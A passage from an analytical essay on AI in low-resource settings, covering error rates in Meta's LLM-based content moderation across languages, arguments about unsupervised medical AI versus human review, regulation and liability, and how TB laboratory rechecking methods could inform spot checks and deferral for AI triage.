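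The 400 million figure is invented, and the real share of mistakes may be far lower. But a user whose account was removed would want to know how often removals are wrong. The 0.1% figure also leaves out harmful posts that stayed up.

For those, Meta reports prevalence, which it estimates by having reviewers label samples of what people view. The estimate depends heavily on who does the labelling. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the increase to better training and procedures for its reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples.

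Meta is starting to use AI for this measurement too. If the AI that labels the samples misses the same hate speech as the AI that removes posts, it will count those posts as harmless. Measured prevalence would then fall as the software got worse at recognising hate speech, just as the triage software looked best when nobody checked it. Meta could avoid this by keeping people who know each language on the measurement team, and it says experts will continue to measure performance.

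Central monitoring can catch some faults well. Meta noticed and disclosed a late-2025 bug that more than doubled wrongful removals for what the company calls a very brief period. A sudden jump across the whole platform is much easier to see than a steady error in one small language.

### How an average can hide one language

Meta reported that its AI wrongly removed 13% fewer posts than people did and found 10% more violations, but it has not published the underlying error rates. If people wrongly removed 100 posts in a test, the AI would have wrongly removed 87. If people found 60 of every 100 violations, the AI would have found 66 and missed 34. These would be useful improvements, but a Hausa speaker can't tell from either figure whether moderation of her language got better.

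The table shows why, with invented numbers for a million decisions.

| Language | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 950,000 | 95,000 (10%) | 76,000 (8%) |
| One smaller language | 50,000 | 5,000 (10%) | 11,000 (22%) |
| All together | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 87,000 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but more than twice as many as before in the smaller language. The overall figure doesn't show whether moderation in that language got better or worse. The total would also be 87,000 if the AI made 84,500 mistakes in the widely used languages and 2,500 in the smaller one, but mistakes in the smaller language would then have halved.

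An average can also hide opposite errors. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR concluded in 2022 that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. A single figure for both languages could have looked normal.

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. With about six billion people online, the remaining 2% would be some 120 million people. More importantly, coverage means that the systems can process a language, and Meta's announcements don't give their accuracy in any language.

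### Counting mistakes from outside

Meta doesn't publish errors by language, so campaigners collect cases themselves. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 (about 18 a month) and 657 in the first six months of 2026 (about 110 a month).

The sixfold increase deserves an explanation, and it fits what the employees described. But it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many accounts Meta took down in total or how many of those takedowns were mistakes. Some of the accounts reported to the group may have broken the rules. The group also counts only the cases it hears about, and publicity about the first wave could easily have led more users to contact it. If one affected user in 200 did so in 2025 and six in 200 did so in 2026, the count would rise sixfold even if Meta took down no more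 accounts than before.

The increase is even weaker evidence about low-resource languages. According to bdnews24.com, monitoring groups saw surges in restrictions during political events in places such as Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the US. A shopkeeper in northern Nigeria who loses his Facebook page probably hasn't heard of Repro Uncensored, so a low count from his region would not be reassuring.

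X, formerly Twitter, is an earlier example of a platform that cut its safety staff. After Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and dismantled much of its safety operation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that the use of derogatory terms for gay men rose by 58% and for transgender people by 62%, according to APC. However, X also reinstated suspended accounts, and Musk publicly called moderation censorship. Either could have increased abuse without any cut in staff. Meta's loosening of its rules in January 2025 similarly complicates comparisons of its platforms before and after the move to LLMs.

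### What makes some languages harder to moderate

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, studied moderation in four low-resource languages in 2024 and 2025: Maghrebi Arabic in North Africa, Kiswahili in East Africa, Tamil in South Asia and Quechua in the Andes. It found that moderators in North Africa had to judge posts from across the Arab world, including some in dialects they did not know well. A Moroccan moderator might have to judge a joke in Iraqi dialect, for example. Such a system includes human review, but the moderator has some of the same trouble as a nurse who approves X-rays without being able to read them.

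A study of content moderation in Kiswahili found that Meta applies largely the same rules everywhere, while JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, relies on local moderators and rules suited to its users. An LLM could in principle apply local rules cheaply, but someone who knows the place would have to write them.

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI researchers and practitioners who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. The experts said a shortage of data contributes to poor results, but they also blamed technology companies, which hold most of the relevant posts, share little with local researchers, and expect too little profit from these markets to invest much in moderation.

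More data would not solve everything, they argued, because developers built many of their methods around English. In Kiswahili, a single word can be a whole sentence. "Tutawaua" means "we will kill them", while "hatutawaua" means "we will not kill them". Software that splits words in ways suited to English may lose the prefix "ha-", which makes the sentence negative. People also mix languages within a post, and many Tamil speakers type Tamil in Roman letters. A program that discards unfamiliar spellings as noise may remove words that are essential to the post's meaning.

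In 2025, Muhammad and colleagues published AfriHate, a collection of posts in 15 African languages that allows more direct tests. Native speakers who knew the local culture labelled each post as hateful, abusive or neither. The researchers tested various models, including LLMs, and found that performance depended heavily on the language, which is a good reason to distrust any single score for "African languages" and even more reason to distrust a single worldwide score.

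Some of the weaknesses the 22 experts described may no longer exist. All of these studies are older than the systems Meta began to deploy in March 2026, and LLMs have improved quickly. In the Rwandan study of health workers' questions, four models did almost as well in Kinyarwanda as in English. A model that can answer a medical question in Kinyarwanda can probably also understand most Facebook posts in the language.

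Moderation is harder than answering health questions in one respect, because people who spread hatred often don't want the software to understand them. They can change a spelling, use an innocent word as code or allude to a local event from the day before. Roman letters made LLMs less accurate on Indian health messages, even though the senders weren't trying to deceive anyone. Meta says its new systems can adapt to regional code words and slang, which would be an advance over the older classifiers. It could show this by publishing separate results for languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil.

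Whether an LLM improves moderation also depends on what a language had before. For a language that Meta's older systems did not cover, even a mediocre LLM may find threats that nobody at the company could read. Hausa speakers had moderators in Nairobi who knew their language, at least until the centre closed in 2023, so for them an LLM is an improvement only if it does better than those moderators did. Meta's announcements do not give an error rate for either.

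## Is AI without supervision better than no service at all?

Supporters of unsupervised AI often compare it with nothing, because they believe that many patients now have nothing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many people have no access to a qualified expert.
2. An AI system would do better for them than whatever they have now.
3. A rule that an expert must review the system's output would keep it from these people, because there are no experts to do the reviewing.
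4. The rule therefore costs lives.

*The Risk of Standing Still* (Agarwal, Assamoi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, makes one of the fullest arguments for judging AI against current practice. It argues that regulators look hard at the risks of adopting a new tool but seldom count the harm done by waiting. In its view, governments should judge AI the way doctors judge chemotherapy, which they give despite its toxicity because untreated cancer is worse. The paper suggests that governments don't do this because voters are more likely to blame them for a harm they visibly caused than for deaths that would have happened anyway.

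Vota (2025) writes in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that withholding generative AI from poorer countries' health systems will soon be "as morally indefensible as denying any other life-saving intervention".

### What people have now

The claim that many people have no expert to read their X-rays is largely right. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, or about one for every 233,000. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the country would need over 5,000 to match the OECD average, and no training programme will produce that many soon.

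The argument that unsupervised AI is better than no service is weaker for everyday care. Agarwal and colleagues say the alternative to AI is often no care at all, or a community health worker with minimal diagnostic support, but those are very different baselines for comparison. A mother with a feverish child may also walk to a clinic that has a nurse, ask at a pharmacy, or type her question into a general chatbot on her own phone.

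The paper warns that patients turn to consumer AI when health systems are slow to adopt their own. This is a good reason to offer a tested service, since the realistic alternative may be an untested one. But the official service then has to be better than the chatbot patients already have, which is harder than being better than no service.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that timely, high-quality care could treat. That total includes people who reached a clinic and got poor care, so it doesn't show how many of those who died had no care at all.

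In Cambodia, most of the women who die in childbirth or soon after now reach a health facility. In Think Global Health, an obstetrician who worked there for more than ten years cites national audits showing that reported deaths fell from 176 in 2010 to 59 in 2017, while the share of these women who had given birth in a facility rose from 55.3% to 81.6%. The obstetrician concludes that survival now depends entirely on the quality of emergency care. That is a bit too strong, because a payment scheme for midwives had tripled the number of births in facilities, so a larger share of the deaths would have occurred there even if care had stayed the same. Still, an AI tool for these women has to improve on the care at a staffed hospital.

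### When the advice is worse than none

AI can be worse for people than no service if it reassures those who would otherwise have gone for help. Suppose 50 people with dangerous symptoms consult a chatbot that recognises 80% of such cases. It tells 40 of them to go to hospital, and 32 go. It tells the other ten to rest, but one goes anyway, so 33 reach a hospital in total.

If only 20 of the 50 would have gone to hospital without the chatbot, it gets 13 more people there, but if 40 would have gone, it keeps seven away. These numbers are invented, but the same software can help in one district and do harm in another. A developer who reports only the 80% leaves out how many people would have sought care on their own, which determines whether the chatbot helps or harms.

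Most evidence that AI does better doesn't include that figure either. Vota relies partly on results from a Microsoft system that diagnosed hard cases four times as accurately as physicians, but the cases were simulated and the system could order tests. Many rural clinics have no laboratory, and the simulations didn't account for whether patients could afford the bus to hospital.

Agarwal and colleagues give two examples of AI that "reached populations that the existing system could not". The first is an algorithm that monitored patients for sepsis in San Diego and cut deaths in hospital by 17%, but those patients were already in hospital, with staff who could treat them. The second is a therapy chatbot with more than 14 million users in 35 countries. It may well reach people who have no therapist, but the paper's source for its benefits is the chatbot's own website.

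Researchers who have tested AI advice with real patients in African clinics have found no clear improvement in patients' health or care plans. So unsupervised AI could plausibly do better than an ordinary primary care clinic, but this has not yet been established. The case is much stronger for TB software where nobody else can read the X-ray.

A correct warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The obstetrician in Cambodia describes a woman who bled heavily after giving birth in 2016. A colleague tried for more than two hours to stop the bleeding before phoning for help, and the patient barely survived. An AI tool might have flagged her as high priority, but the hospital had never clearly told its staff when to call someone senior. The obstetrician wants donors to fund AI pilots only in hospitals that already have such rules, proper handovers and reviews of near misses.

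### Do the rules really demand a reviewer?

In a comment on Vota's article, Chris Zielinski asked what staffing benefit remains if a physician has to be present whenever a clinic uses AI. He was arguing for human control, but his question is also the best reason to think that requiring a reviewer would block deployment. Rwanda, for example, could hardly afford over US$13 million a year for experts to check every answer to its community health workers. But Noora Health has staff who answer more than 50,000 questions a month, so review before the patient gets an answer is sometimes feasible.

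Even the EU AI Act, the strictest well-known law on AI, does not require in its *Article 14* that a doctor approve each result. The article requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Separate confirmation by two people is required only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, with some exceptions.

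A TB programme might therefore comply if qualified staff monitored the results and could switch off the software. But a regulator could decide that software that sends people home untested needs closer oversight.

Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new start dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone ones and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The change became law in July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Most AI medical devices fall under the later date. Another firm, Taylor Wessing, notes that a separate proposal to revise EU medical device rules could limit how far the AI Act applies to these devices.

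The Act covers systems that are sold in the EU or whose output is used there, so it normally wouldn't apply to a European company that sold a diagnostic tool only to clinics in Chad.

UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* is worded more strictly. It asks governments to ensure that humans always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, and adds that, as a rule, nobody should cede life and death decisions to AI. Read literally, this would rule out a chatbot that alone decides whether a pregnant woman's headache is an emergency. But the recommendation is not binding, and it also says that human oversight can include "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals, which leaves some room for a public body to do part of that oversight.

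In its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which handle images and other data as well as text, WHO recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve these systems for health care and require independent audits after release. In its TB recommendation, WHO also accepts software in place of a human reader for one narrow task, interpreting X-rays.

Some countries may have no rule that would block unsupervised AI. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult, the tool in the Penda trial, was outside its remit. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) cites a developer in Mexico who said that, without an AI law, companies either get approval abroad to win credibility or simply launch their product. For a minister in such a country who wants more AI in clinics, problems such as electricity supply are probably bigger obstacles than a reviewer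 requirement.

### Certifying the system instead of staffing the loop

A state that wants a safeguard but has no experts to put in its clinics could check the system before anyone uses it. Kabata and Thaldar, legal scholars at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, proposed this in 2024 after reviewing the literature on human-in-the-loop rules.

They found that such rules generally call for a medical expert, who must correct errors, explain the decision and respect the patient's values. But many clinics use AI because they have no such expert. One of their examples is Ubenwa, an app used in rural Nigeria to detect birth asphyxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in newborns. Requiring an expert to review its output would defeat its purpose.

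Kabata and Thaldar base their alternative on the human right to science, everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. They argue that this right requires a state to remove laws that unjustifiably keep people from useful technology, and to certify and regulate that technology so that it is safe. People harmed by the technology must also have a legal remedy. Human oversight would continue, but the state would provide it instead of the clinician. They contrast the EU, which they see as mainly controlling the use of medical AI, with China, which promotes it in rural areas that are short of doctors. They want a model closer to China's that still deals with risk.

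The proposal has an advantage over putting a reviewer in each clinic. A clinic that misses four cases a year among nearly 1,800 cleared patients will probably never notice them. A national agency could test the software on several thousand people, examine all of them regardless of the software's result, and count the missed cases. It would need to do this only once for each version, and every clinic would benefit.

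However, Kabata and Thaldar go too far when they say that certification ensures safety. Certification can't correct the system's mistake about a particular patient. A certificate can also go out of date, as the CAD4TB updates showed. Software that works well in the capital may do badly in a district where more people have HIV.

A state that certifies software for use without a specialist must test it without one. Foreign regulators often approve software on the assumption that a doctor will look at the output. If the software is right 90% of the time and a radiologist catches half of its errors, the approved combination is right about 95% of the time, but in a clinic with no radiologist the results are right only 90% of the time.

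### Regulators are short of experts too

The main objection to certification is that a country with too few doctors may also have too few people who can evaluate AI. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports interviews with 21 AI researchers and developers in 13 countries, many of whom described this problem. One participant in Kenya said innovators were at kilometre ten while regulators were "just starting to run". Another offered to train regulators but took six or seven months to get a single agency to talk, because officials didn't know who was responsible for AI. Some agencies applied rules meant for hardware to software. As a result, some tools were delayed for no good reason and others escaped scrutiny.

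Ethics committees, which approve research on people, had similar trouble. Participants complained that committees were too cautious and caused delays without making anyone safer. These accounts all come from people who build or study AI. The researchers interviewed no regulators, who might have said some of these delays were part of their job. Still, an agency that struggles to hire pharmacists probably also struggles to hire people who understand machine learning.

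Kabata and Thaldar don't address this objection, but one reply is that regulating AI systems takes far fewer experts than putting a reviewer in every clinic. A dozen specialists could assess the handful of systems that a small country's clinics use, while 1,000 clinics would need at least 1,000 reviewers.

Countries can also share the work of testing. WHO has already approved six TB products after independent testing, and a ministry that relies on that approval only has to check how the software performs on its own patients. Regional agencies could likewise test and approve chatbots in languages spoken in several countries, such as Swahili. The interviewees favoured partnerships and training, though they worried that relying on foreign experts would bring in rules designed for richer countries.

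Having developers train regulators is a worse solution. It may be the only training available, but regulators then learn what to look for from the companies they are supposed to judge.

Agarwal and colleagues would shift more of the effort to the period after approval, with regulators monitoring a tool's performance and bias in use. This would help with drift and local differences, but it depends on counting errors, and an unsupervised service often can't count the cases it misses. Their risk score combines how likely a harmful event is, how severe it would be, and how likely people are to detect it before it does harm. Removing the reviewer makes detection less likely, so by this method an unsupervised tool is riskier than the same tool with a competent reviewer and deserves closer scrutiny.

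### A lower standard for poorer patients?

Critics object that the "better than nothing" argument creates a double standard, in which patients in rich countries get AI plus a doctor and patients in poor countries get AI alone. UNESCO says companies that follow ethical standards at home should also follow them when they export to countries without such standards. Agarwal and colleagues reply that comparing a tool with current practice doesn't mean accepting a lower standard of safety.

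A patient with no doctor can reasonably accept a tool that a patient with a good doctor would refuse, just as people accept a risky operation when the alternative is death. But this does not justify leaving out a safeguard that the country could have had. Some of Africa's unemployed nurses and midwives, for example, could check a chatbot's advice on pregnancy. A company that sells that chatbot with human review in Europe but without it in Nigeria should have to show that review in Nigeria was impossible, not merely an expense it preferred to avoid.

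A second complaint is that people become test subjects without the protections of a trial. In the Penda trial, staff telephoned patients afterwards, and independent reviewers examined every serious event. A patient whose clinic starts using a similar tool outside a trial gets no such call, even though the developer may learn from her case. WHO's 2024 guidance suggests that governments prohibit experimental use outside trials. This seems right for a new tool that gives medical advice, but enforcing it would cause delays, since trials take time and money.

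Recourse is also harder to get. Zielinski points out that a patient can seek redress when a person makes a diagnostic error, and he asks what happens when AI makes one. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who is accountable for an AI-assisted decision, ask for a person to reconsider it, and get a remedy for avoidable harm. A service without a reviewer could still offer some of this cheaply by printing a telephone number on the result slip and naming an official who must reply. This would have helped the families in Telangana, though it wouldn't help someone who never learns of the mistake.

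The third complaint is about dependence on foreign suppliers. Babylon, a British digital health company, invested in Rwanda and later collapsed. The University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026) describes what followed as a governance problem rather than a technological failure, because nobody was accountable when the system disappeared. A supplier that stays in business may still have little reason to adapt its product. AuntMinnie's *WHO* reports an example from the World Health Organization in which a health ministry in a poor country asks a model to summarise how to treat a disease and gets an approach suitable only for a rich country.

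If a clinic has let its staff go or stopped training them by the time the supplier leaves, its patients may end up with less care than they had before the clinic started using AI. The "better than nothing" comparison leaves this out because it covers only the day the tool is switched on.

### Three proposals in The Lancet

In a Lancet essay, Abulibdeh and colleagues call human review of medical AI largely symbolic, but they don't conclude that AI should work alone. They want to spread responsibility beyond the individual clinician. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people who contribute to an unjust system share responsibility for changing it, even if none of them is to blame for a particular harm. They make three proposals.

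Clinicians would weigh the AI's output alongside their own views in a shared discussion, rather than simply approve or reject it. This could help in a clinic where a nurse and a clinical officer can talk through a difficult case. It would not help someone using a chatbot at home, and it takes time that an 11-minute visit may not allow.

Communities would own part of the governance and have the authority to suspend a harmful system. People who live with a system often know things its managers don't. Families in Telangana knew that they owned no car, and a Kikuyu speaker knows whether a word is a slur. A community is much less likely to notice that TB software misses one case in four, because the missed patients look like everybody else until they fall ill. And if the software finds 20 TB cases a month and nobody else can read the X-rays, suspending it for three months could leave 60 people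 undiagnosed. A community board would need good figures on the harm from both running and suspending a system, and somebody independent to explain them.

The organisations that design and deploy the tools would be liable for harm, and the clinician would no longer carry most of the blame. This would address Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint that "clinician in the loop" rules shift responsibility from developers to doctors. It would also reduce the financial gain from doing without a reviewer, because the company or ministry that saves the wage would have to pay some of the cost of its errors.

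Liability works only if somebody can connect the harm to the software, and a patient wrongly sent home usually can't. WHO's 2024 guidance suggests some ways around this. A court could presume that the system caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. The law could make a company pay even if it had not been careless, or a fund could compensate patients without proof of fault. WHO warns that strict rules might discourage the use of advanced systems. That risk seems greatest in poor countries, where the expected profit is small and a supplier could easily stay away. A compensation fund, perhaps with money from the donors who pay for the tools, looks like the best fit there.

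### A post that never existed and a post that was cut

The "better than nothing" argument applies to places that never had a reviewer. It doesn't justify dismissing one, because the patients then had something.

Suppose software alone finds 75 of every 100 TB cases. In a refugee camp that has never had a radiologist, most of those 75 would otherwise have been missed. In a town where a radiologist used to find 85, replacing her with the software means missing ten more. Cutting her post might still be right if the programme spent her salary on something that found more than ten extra cases, but patients would be worse off if it kept the money. The South African estimate is about US$6,900 for each extra case found through more testing, so finding more than ten would cost over US$69,000.

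Some cases are harder to classify because the people involved face different choices. When a foreign donor withdraws and a clinic loses its nurses, the clinic manager has to choose between AI and no service, and may be right to install the software even if the donor was wrong to leave. But the donor could have kept paying the nurses, so it can't defend its decision by pointing out that AI is better than no service.

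Cheap AI may also create staff shortages where nurses could have been hired. A finance ministry that can buy advice for four cents a patient has a reason to leave nursing posts unfilled, and after a few years people may come to see the empty posts as normal. Agarwal and colleagues are probably right that training can't close the whole gap within a generation, but that doesn't justify leaving trained nurses without work. This effect on hiring is a prediction, and AI could instead increase hiring, since screening that finds more sick people creates work for the staff who treat them. A ministry could guard against losing posts by recording how many each clinic had and what the staff were catching before the software arrived, and using those figures for every later comparison.

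## How much can be learned from checking only some cases?

A service that can't review every decision may still be able to review some. In the example of the fifty clinics, reviewing everyone whom the triage software clears would take 1,473 hours a year, at a minute each. A programme with a tenth of those hours can use them for spot checks or for deferral. In a spot check, an expert reviews a sample of the system's decisions, usually after the fact. In deferral, the system passes uncertain or dangerous cases to a person and decides the rest itself. Spot checks mainly help a manager find out whether the software is failing, while deferral mainly helps individual patients.

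### How many cases to check

If a share *p* of the cleared cases are misses, a case picked at random has a chance of 1 − *p* of not being one. The chance that *n* such cases are all free of misses is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives:

*Chance of including at least one miss = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

The software in the example misses 200 of the 88,400 people it clears, so *p* is about 0.23%. A sample of 100 cleared cases has only about a 20% chance of including at least one miss. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs to read about 1,320 cases. If she recognises only 60% of the misses she reads, she needs about 2,200 for a 95% chance of catching one.

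The formula also shows that a clean sample proves little. If she finds no misses in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the rate *p* that would still produce such a sample 5% of the time. It is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small. This is the "rule of three" already applied to the Penda trial. After 300 clean checks by a perfect reviewer, which many managers would find reassuring, the rate could still be 1%, or 884 missed people a year. That is more than four times the true number.

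A large failure is easier to find. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, it would miss 600 people, and the same reviewer, who recognises 60% of the missed cases she checks, would need about 740 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But finding one wouldn't show that sensitivity had fallen, because even at 90% she would find an average of one per 740 checks. With 2,200 checks, she would find about three misses at 90% and nine at 70%. If the manager investigated whenever she found six or more, he would detect the fall 88% of the time, and if sensitivity were still 90%, he would investigate needlessly 8% of the time.

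Those 2,200 checks take 37 hours a year across fifty clinics, less than one working week. That is little time for a reasonable chance of noticing that the software has begun to miss three times as many people. The checks directly help very few patients, since the reviewer finds only three of the 200 who need care.

Her own mistakes are a bigger problem than the hours the checking takes. If she wrongly doubts 1% of the people the software correctly cleared, she will report about 22 false misses along with the three real ones. A manager who counted all 25 would get a miss rate about eight times as high as the three real misses give. Someone has to examine the 25 people, or at least read their records again, before the count is much use.

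### Choosing which cases to check

Most people in a random sample are obviously well. If the software gives each person a score, the reviewer can take more cases from just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common. Suppose the tenth of cleared cases nearest the threshold (8,840 people) contains 120 of the 200 misses, and the other 79,560 cases contain 80. If she checks 1,100 cases from each group, she will find about ten misses in the same 37 hours, instead of the three she would find with a random sample.

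To recover the overall rate, she has to weight each miss by the number of people it represents. Each checked case near the threshold stands for about eight people (8,840 ÷ 1,100), and each checked case elsewhere for about 72. If she finds nine misses near the threshold and one elsewhere, the weighted total is about 145. She recognises only 60% of misses, so she divides by 0.6 and gets an estimate of 241, fairly close to the true 200. Without the weights, she would have estimated 670.

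The estimate is still uncertain, because half of it comes from the one miss far from the threshold. If she had found none there, the estimate would have been about 120, and if she had found two, about 360. A programme that wants a reliable overall rate therefore can't take nearly all its checks from cases near the threshold.

New sites and poorly served groups should also get more than an even share of the checks. If 2,200 checks are spread evenly, each clinic gets 44, and finding no misses in 44 checks rules out only miss rates above about 7%. That would be of little use to a clinic that has just bought different equipment.

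Fewer checks are enough where errors are common. In the invented example of a social media platform, AI made mistakes in 22% of decisions in one smaller language, compared with 10% for the people it replaced. A random sample of 300 posts from the whole platform would include only about 15 in that language. A random sample of 300 posts in that language alone would put the error rate at roughly 17% to 27%, which is precise enough to show that moderation had got worse. The platform would need a reviewer who reads the language, but only for a few days.

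### What TB laboratories learned from rechecking slides

Laboratories in poor countries have used spot checks for decades. In smear microscopy, a TB test that is older and cheaper than Xpert, a technician spreads sputum on a glass slide, stains it and looks for the bacteria under a microscope. If she keeps the slide, a second person can read it again later.

Supervisors traditionally reread all the positive slides and 10% of the negative ones. In 2002, the CDC and APHL, two US public health organisations, coordinated international guidelines that dropped this rule because it overburdened busy laboratories and left too few slides checked in small ones. The guidelines replaced it with lot quality assurance sampling, a method from factory inspection. An inspector takes a small sample from a batch, or lot, and accepts the batch unless the sample contains more than a set number of faults.

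The table compares the two rules for laboratories where 10% of slides are positive. The figures for the older rule are calculated from the number of slides.

| Negative slides a year | Slides to recheck under the older rule | Slides to recheck under the 2002 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 211 | 96 |
| 50,000 | about 10,600 | 104 |

The new sample hardly grows with the size of the laboratory, because the chance of finding an error depends mainly on how many slides the supervisor checks and how common errors are. The sample sizes are based on a target sensitivity of 80%, measured against the supervisors' reading. At that sensitivity, a technician who reports 10 positives in 100 slides has missed about 2.5 others, or nearly 3% of the slides she called negative. The rule of three then gives a little over 100 slides, close to the guidelines' numbers. The triage example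 needs over ten times as many checks because its misses are more than ten times rarer.

If the sample contains no errors, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the laboratory met the target. A single error is a warning, and the supervisor has to judge whether it was bad luck or a sign of a problem such as a faulty microscope. The guidelines stress that the method assesses the laboratory and can't confirm any individual patient's diagnosis.

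The guidelines also include some safeguards that would suit AI. The supervisor picks slides from the laboratory's register rather than from the box, so a technician can't leave out the bad ones. The person who rereads them doesn't know the original result, and a second expert settles disagreements. If several laboratories' slides produce no disagreements, the guidelines treat this as strong evidence that somebody could see the original results.

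A pilot in Mexico suggests how much it matters to hide the original results from reviewers. WHO's training document *External Quality Assessment* reports that when supervisors in two states knew the original results, they put the laboratories' sensitivity at 99.7% and 98.9%. When they later reread random slides without knowing the results, the figures were 86.7% and 84.7%. The exercises were four years apart and the earlier sample wasn't random, so blinding may not explain the whole difference. But a reviewer who sees that the software has cleared a patient could easily miss an error in the same way, particularly given what experiments have found about automation bias.

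WHO's advice on TB software still includes something like the older rule. Its 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, suggests as one option that a person reread all the X-rays the software classifies as abnormal and 10% of those it classifies as normal. A large programme would probably learn more by rereading fewer of the abnormal X-rays and choosing the normal ones more carefully.

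### How well countries kept it up

A country with limited money can sustain such checks, as Uganda has done. *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program* (Nsawotebba, Ibanda and colleagues, 2023) covers ten years of records from the country's rechecking programme. The programme grew from 660 laboratories in 2008 to 1,405 in 2017, and the planned sample was only 40 slides per laboratory per year. When supervisors missed a visit, they collected extra slides the next time.

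In the 660 laboratories that took part throughout, false negatives fell from 2.9% to 0.7%, and sensitivity rose from 89% to 95%. The researchers calculated sensitivity by applying the error rates in the sample to all the positive and negative results the laboratories reported, the same weighting as in the triage example. There was no comparison group, so better training or equipment may explain some of the improvement. The share of slides with very few bacteria, which are the easiest to misread, was also somewhat lower by the end.

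Forty slides are too few to learn much about one laboratory. About 33 of them would be negative, and if all 33 were correct, up to about 9% of the laboratory's negative results could still be wrong. But the supervisors rechecked more than 32,000 slides across the country in 2017, which is plenty to estimate a national error rate. A health ministry could check AI in the same way, by reviewing a few dozen cases from each clinic every year.

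Finding errors doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects them. *Sputum Smear Microscopy* (Van Rie, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial of the guidelines in 13 laboratories in Kinshasa, with 57 slides from each. Supervisors found major errors in eight laboratories. The researchers then gave the technicians a five-day course and new microscopes, but nine months later ten laboratories had major errors. The samples were too small to show a modest improvement, and the course didn't address heavy workloads or poor working conditions. Feedback was also slow, partly because a laboratory in Belgium had to settle the disagreements. That laboratory attributed 10 of the 77 disagreements to mistakes in the national reference laboratory's own checking.

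In Ethiopia the problem was often more basic, because many of the facilities studied had no slides rechecked at all. *External quality assessment of AFB smear microscopy performances and its associated factors* describes 33 private facilities in Addis Ababa, of which 19 had kept no slides, so nobody could recheck their work. *Quality assurance practices in tuberculosis diagnostic health facilities in Ethiopia* found that only 18 of 34 facilities took part in blinded rechecking. Melese, Jerene and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralization of Acid Fast Bacilli(AFB) External Quality Assurance Using Blind Rechecking*, describe how Ethiopia had tried to make participation easier by moving rechecking from a few regional laboratories to more local centres.

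AI has an advantage here because a clinic can store X-rays and scores more easily than boxes of glass slides. A chatbot's messages are just as easy to store but more private. Before signing a contract, a ministry should require suppliers to keep the records and let an outside reviewer choose the sample.

### Letting the software pass on uncertain cases

Deferral sends reviewers the cases where they are most likely to find a miss. Its two basic measures are coverage (the share of cases the system decides alone) and the error rate within that share. Lower coverage should mean fewer errors among the cases the system decides, but more work for reviewers.

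The table continues the triage example for only the 88,400 people whom the software would otherwise clear, on the assumption that the software defers those nearest the threshold first. The reviewer again takes a minute per case and catches 60% of the misses she sees.

| Coverage | Misses among cases the software decides alone | Error rate in those cases | Reviewer's hours | Misses she catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
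| 100% | 200 | 0.23% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 120 | 0.14% | 74 | 48 |
| 90% | 80 | 0.10% | 147 | 72 |
| 50% | 30 | 0.07% | 737 | 102 |

Reviewers find 48 people in the first 74 hours, about one every hour and a half. They find another 30 when coverage drops from 90% to 50%, but each takes almost 20 hours. Deferral is therefore a good use of a small budget, as long as the software is usually uncertain when it is wrong.

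Reviewers don't see the errors that the software makes with high confidence. At 90% coverage, 80 people who need urgent care have scores so far below the threshold that no reviewer sees their records. If a man doesn't mention his chest pain, for example, nothing in his record would make the software less confident. The Indian chatbot ASHABot had the same weakness, because it forwarded only the questions for which it found no answer.

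The software's confidence scores also have to be accurate for local patients. A system is well calibrated if, among people it gives a 2% chance of needing urgent care, about 2% do need it. In a district where advanced HIV is more common, 6% of people with that score might need it. A rule that lets the software clear everyone below 2% could then miss up to three times as many people as the developer expected. As with the thresholds for TB software, a programme has to check calibration on its own patients, including some the software was confident about.

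### A deferral study with patients from Dhaka

Deferral also fails if the person makes the same mistakes as the software. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed a system called CoDoC that takes this into account:

1. It starts with past cases for which the programme has the software's score, a clinician's opinion and the true result.
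2. For each score, it estimates whether the clinician or the software is more likely to be right.
3. It defers new cases whose scores fall in the range where the clinician does better, and lets the software decide the others.

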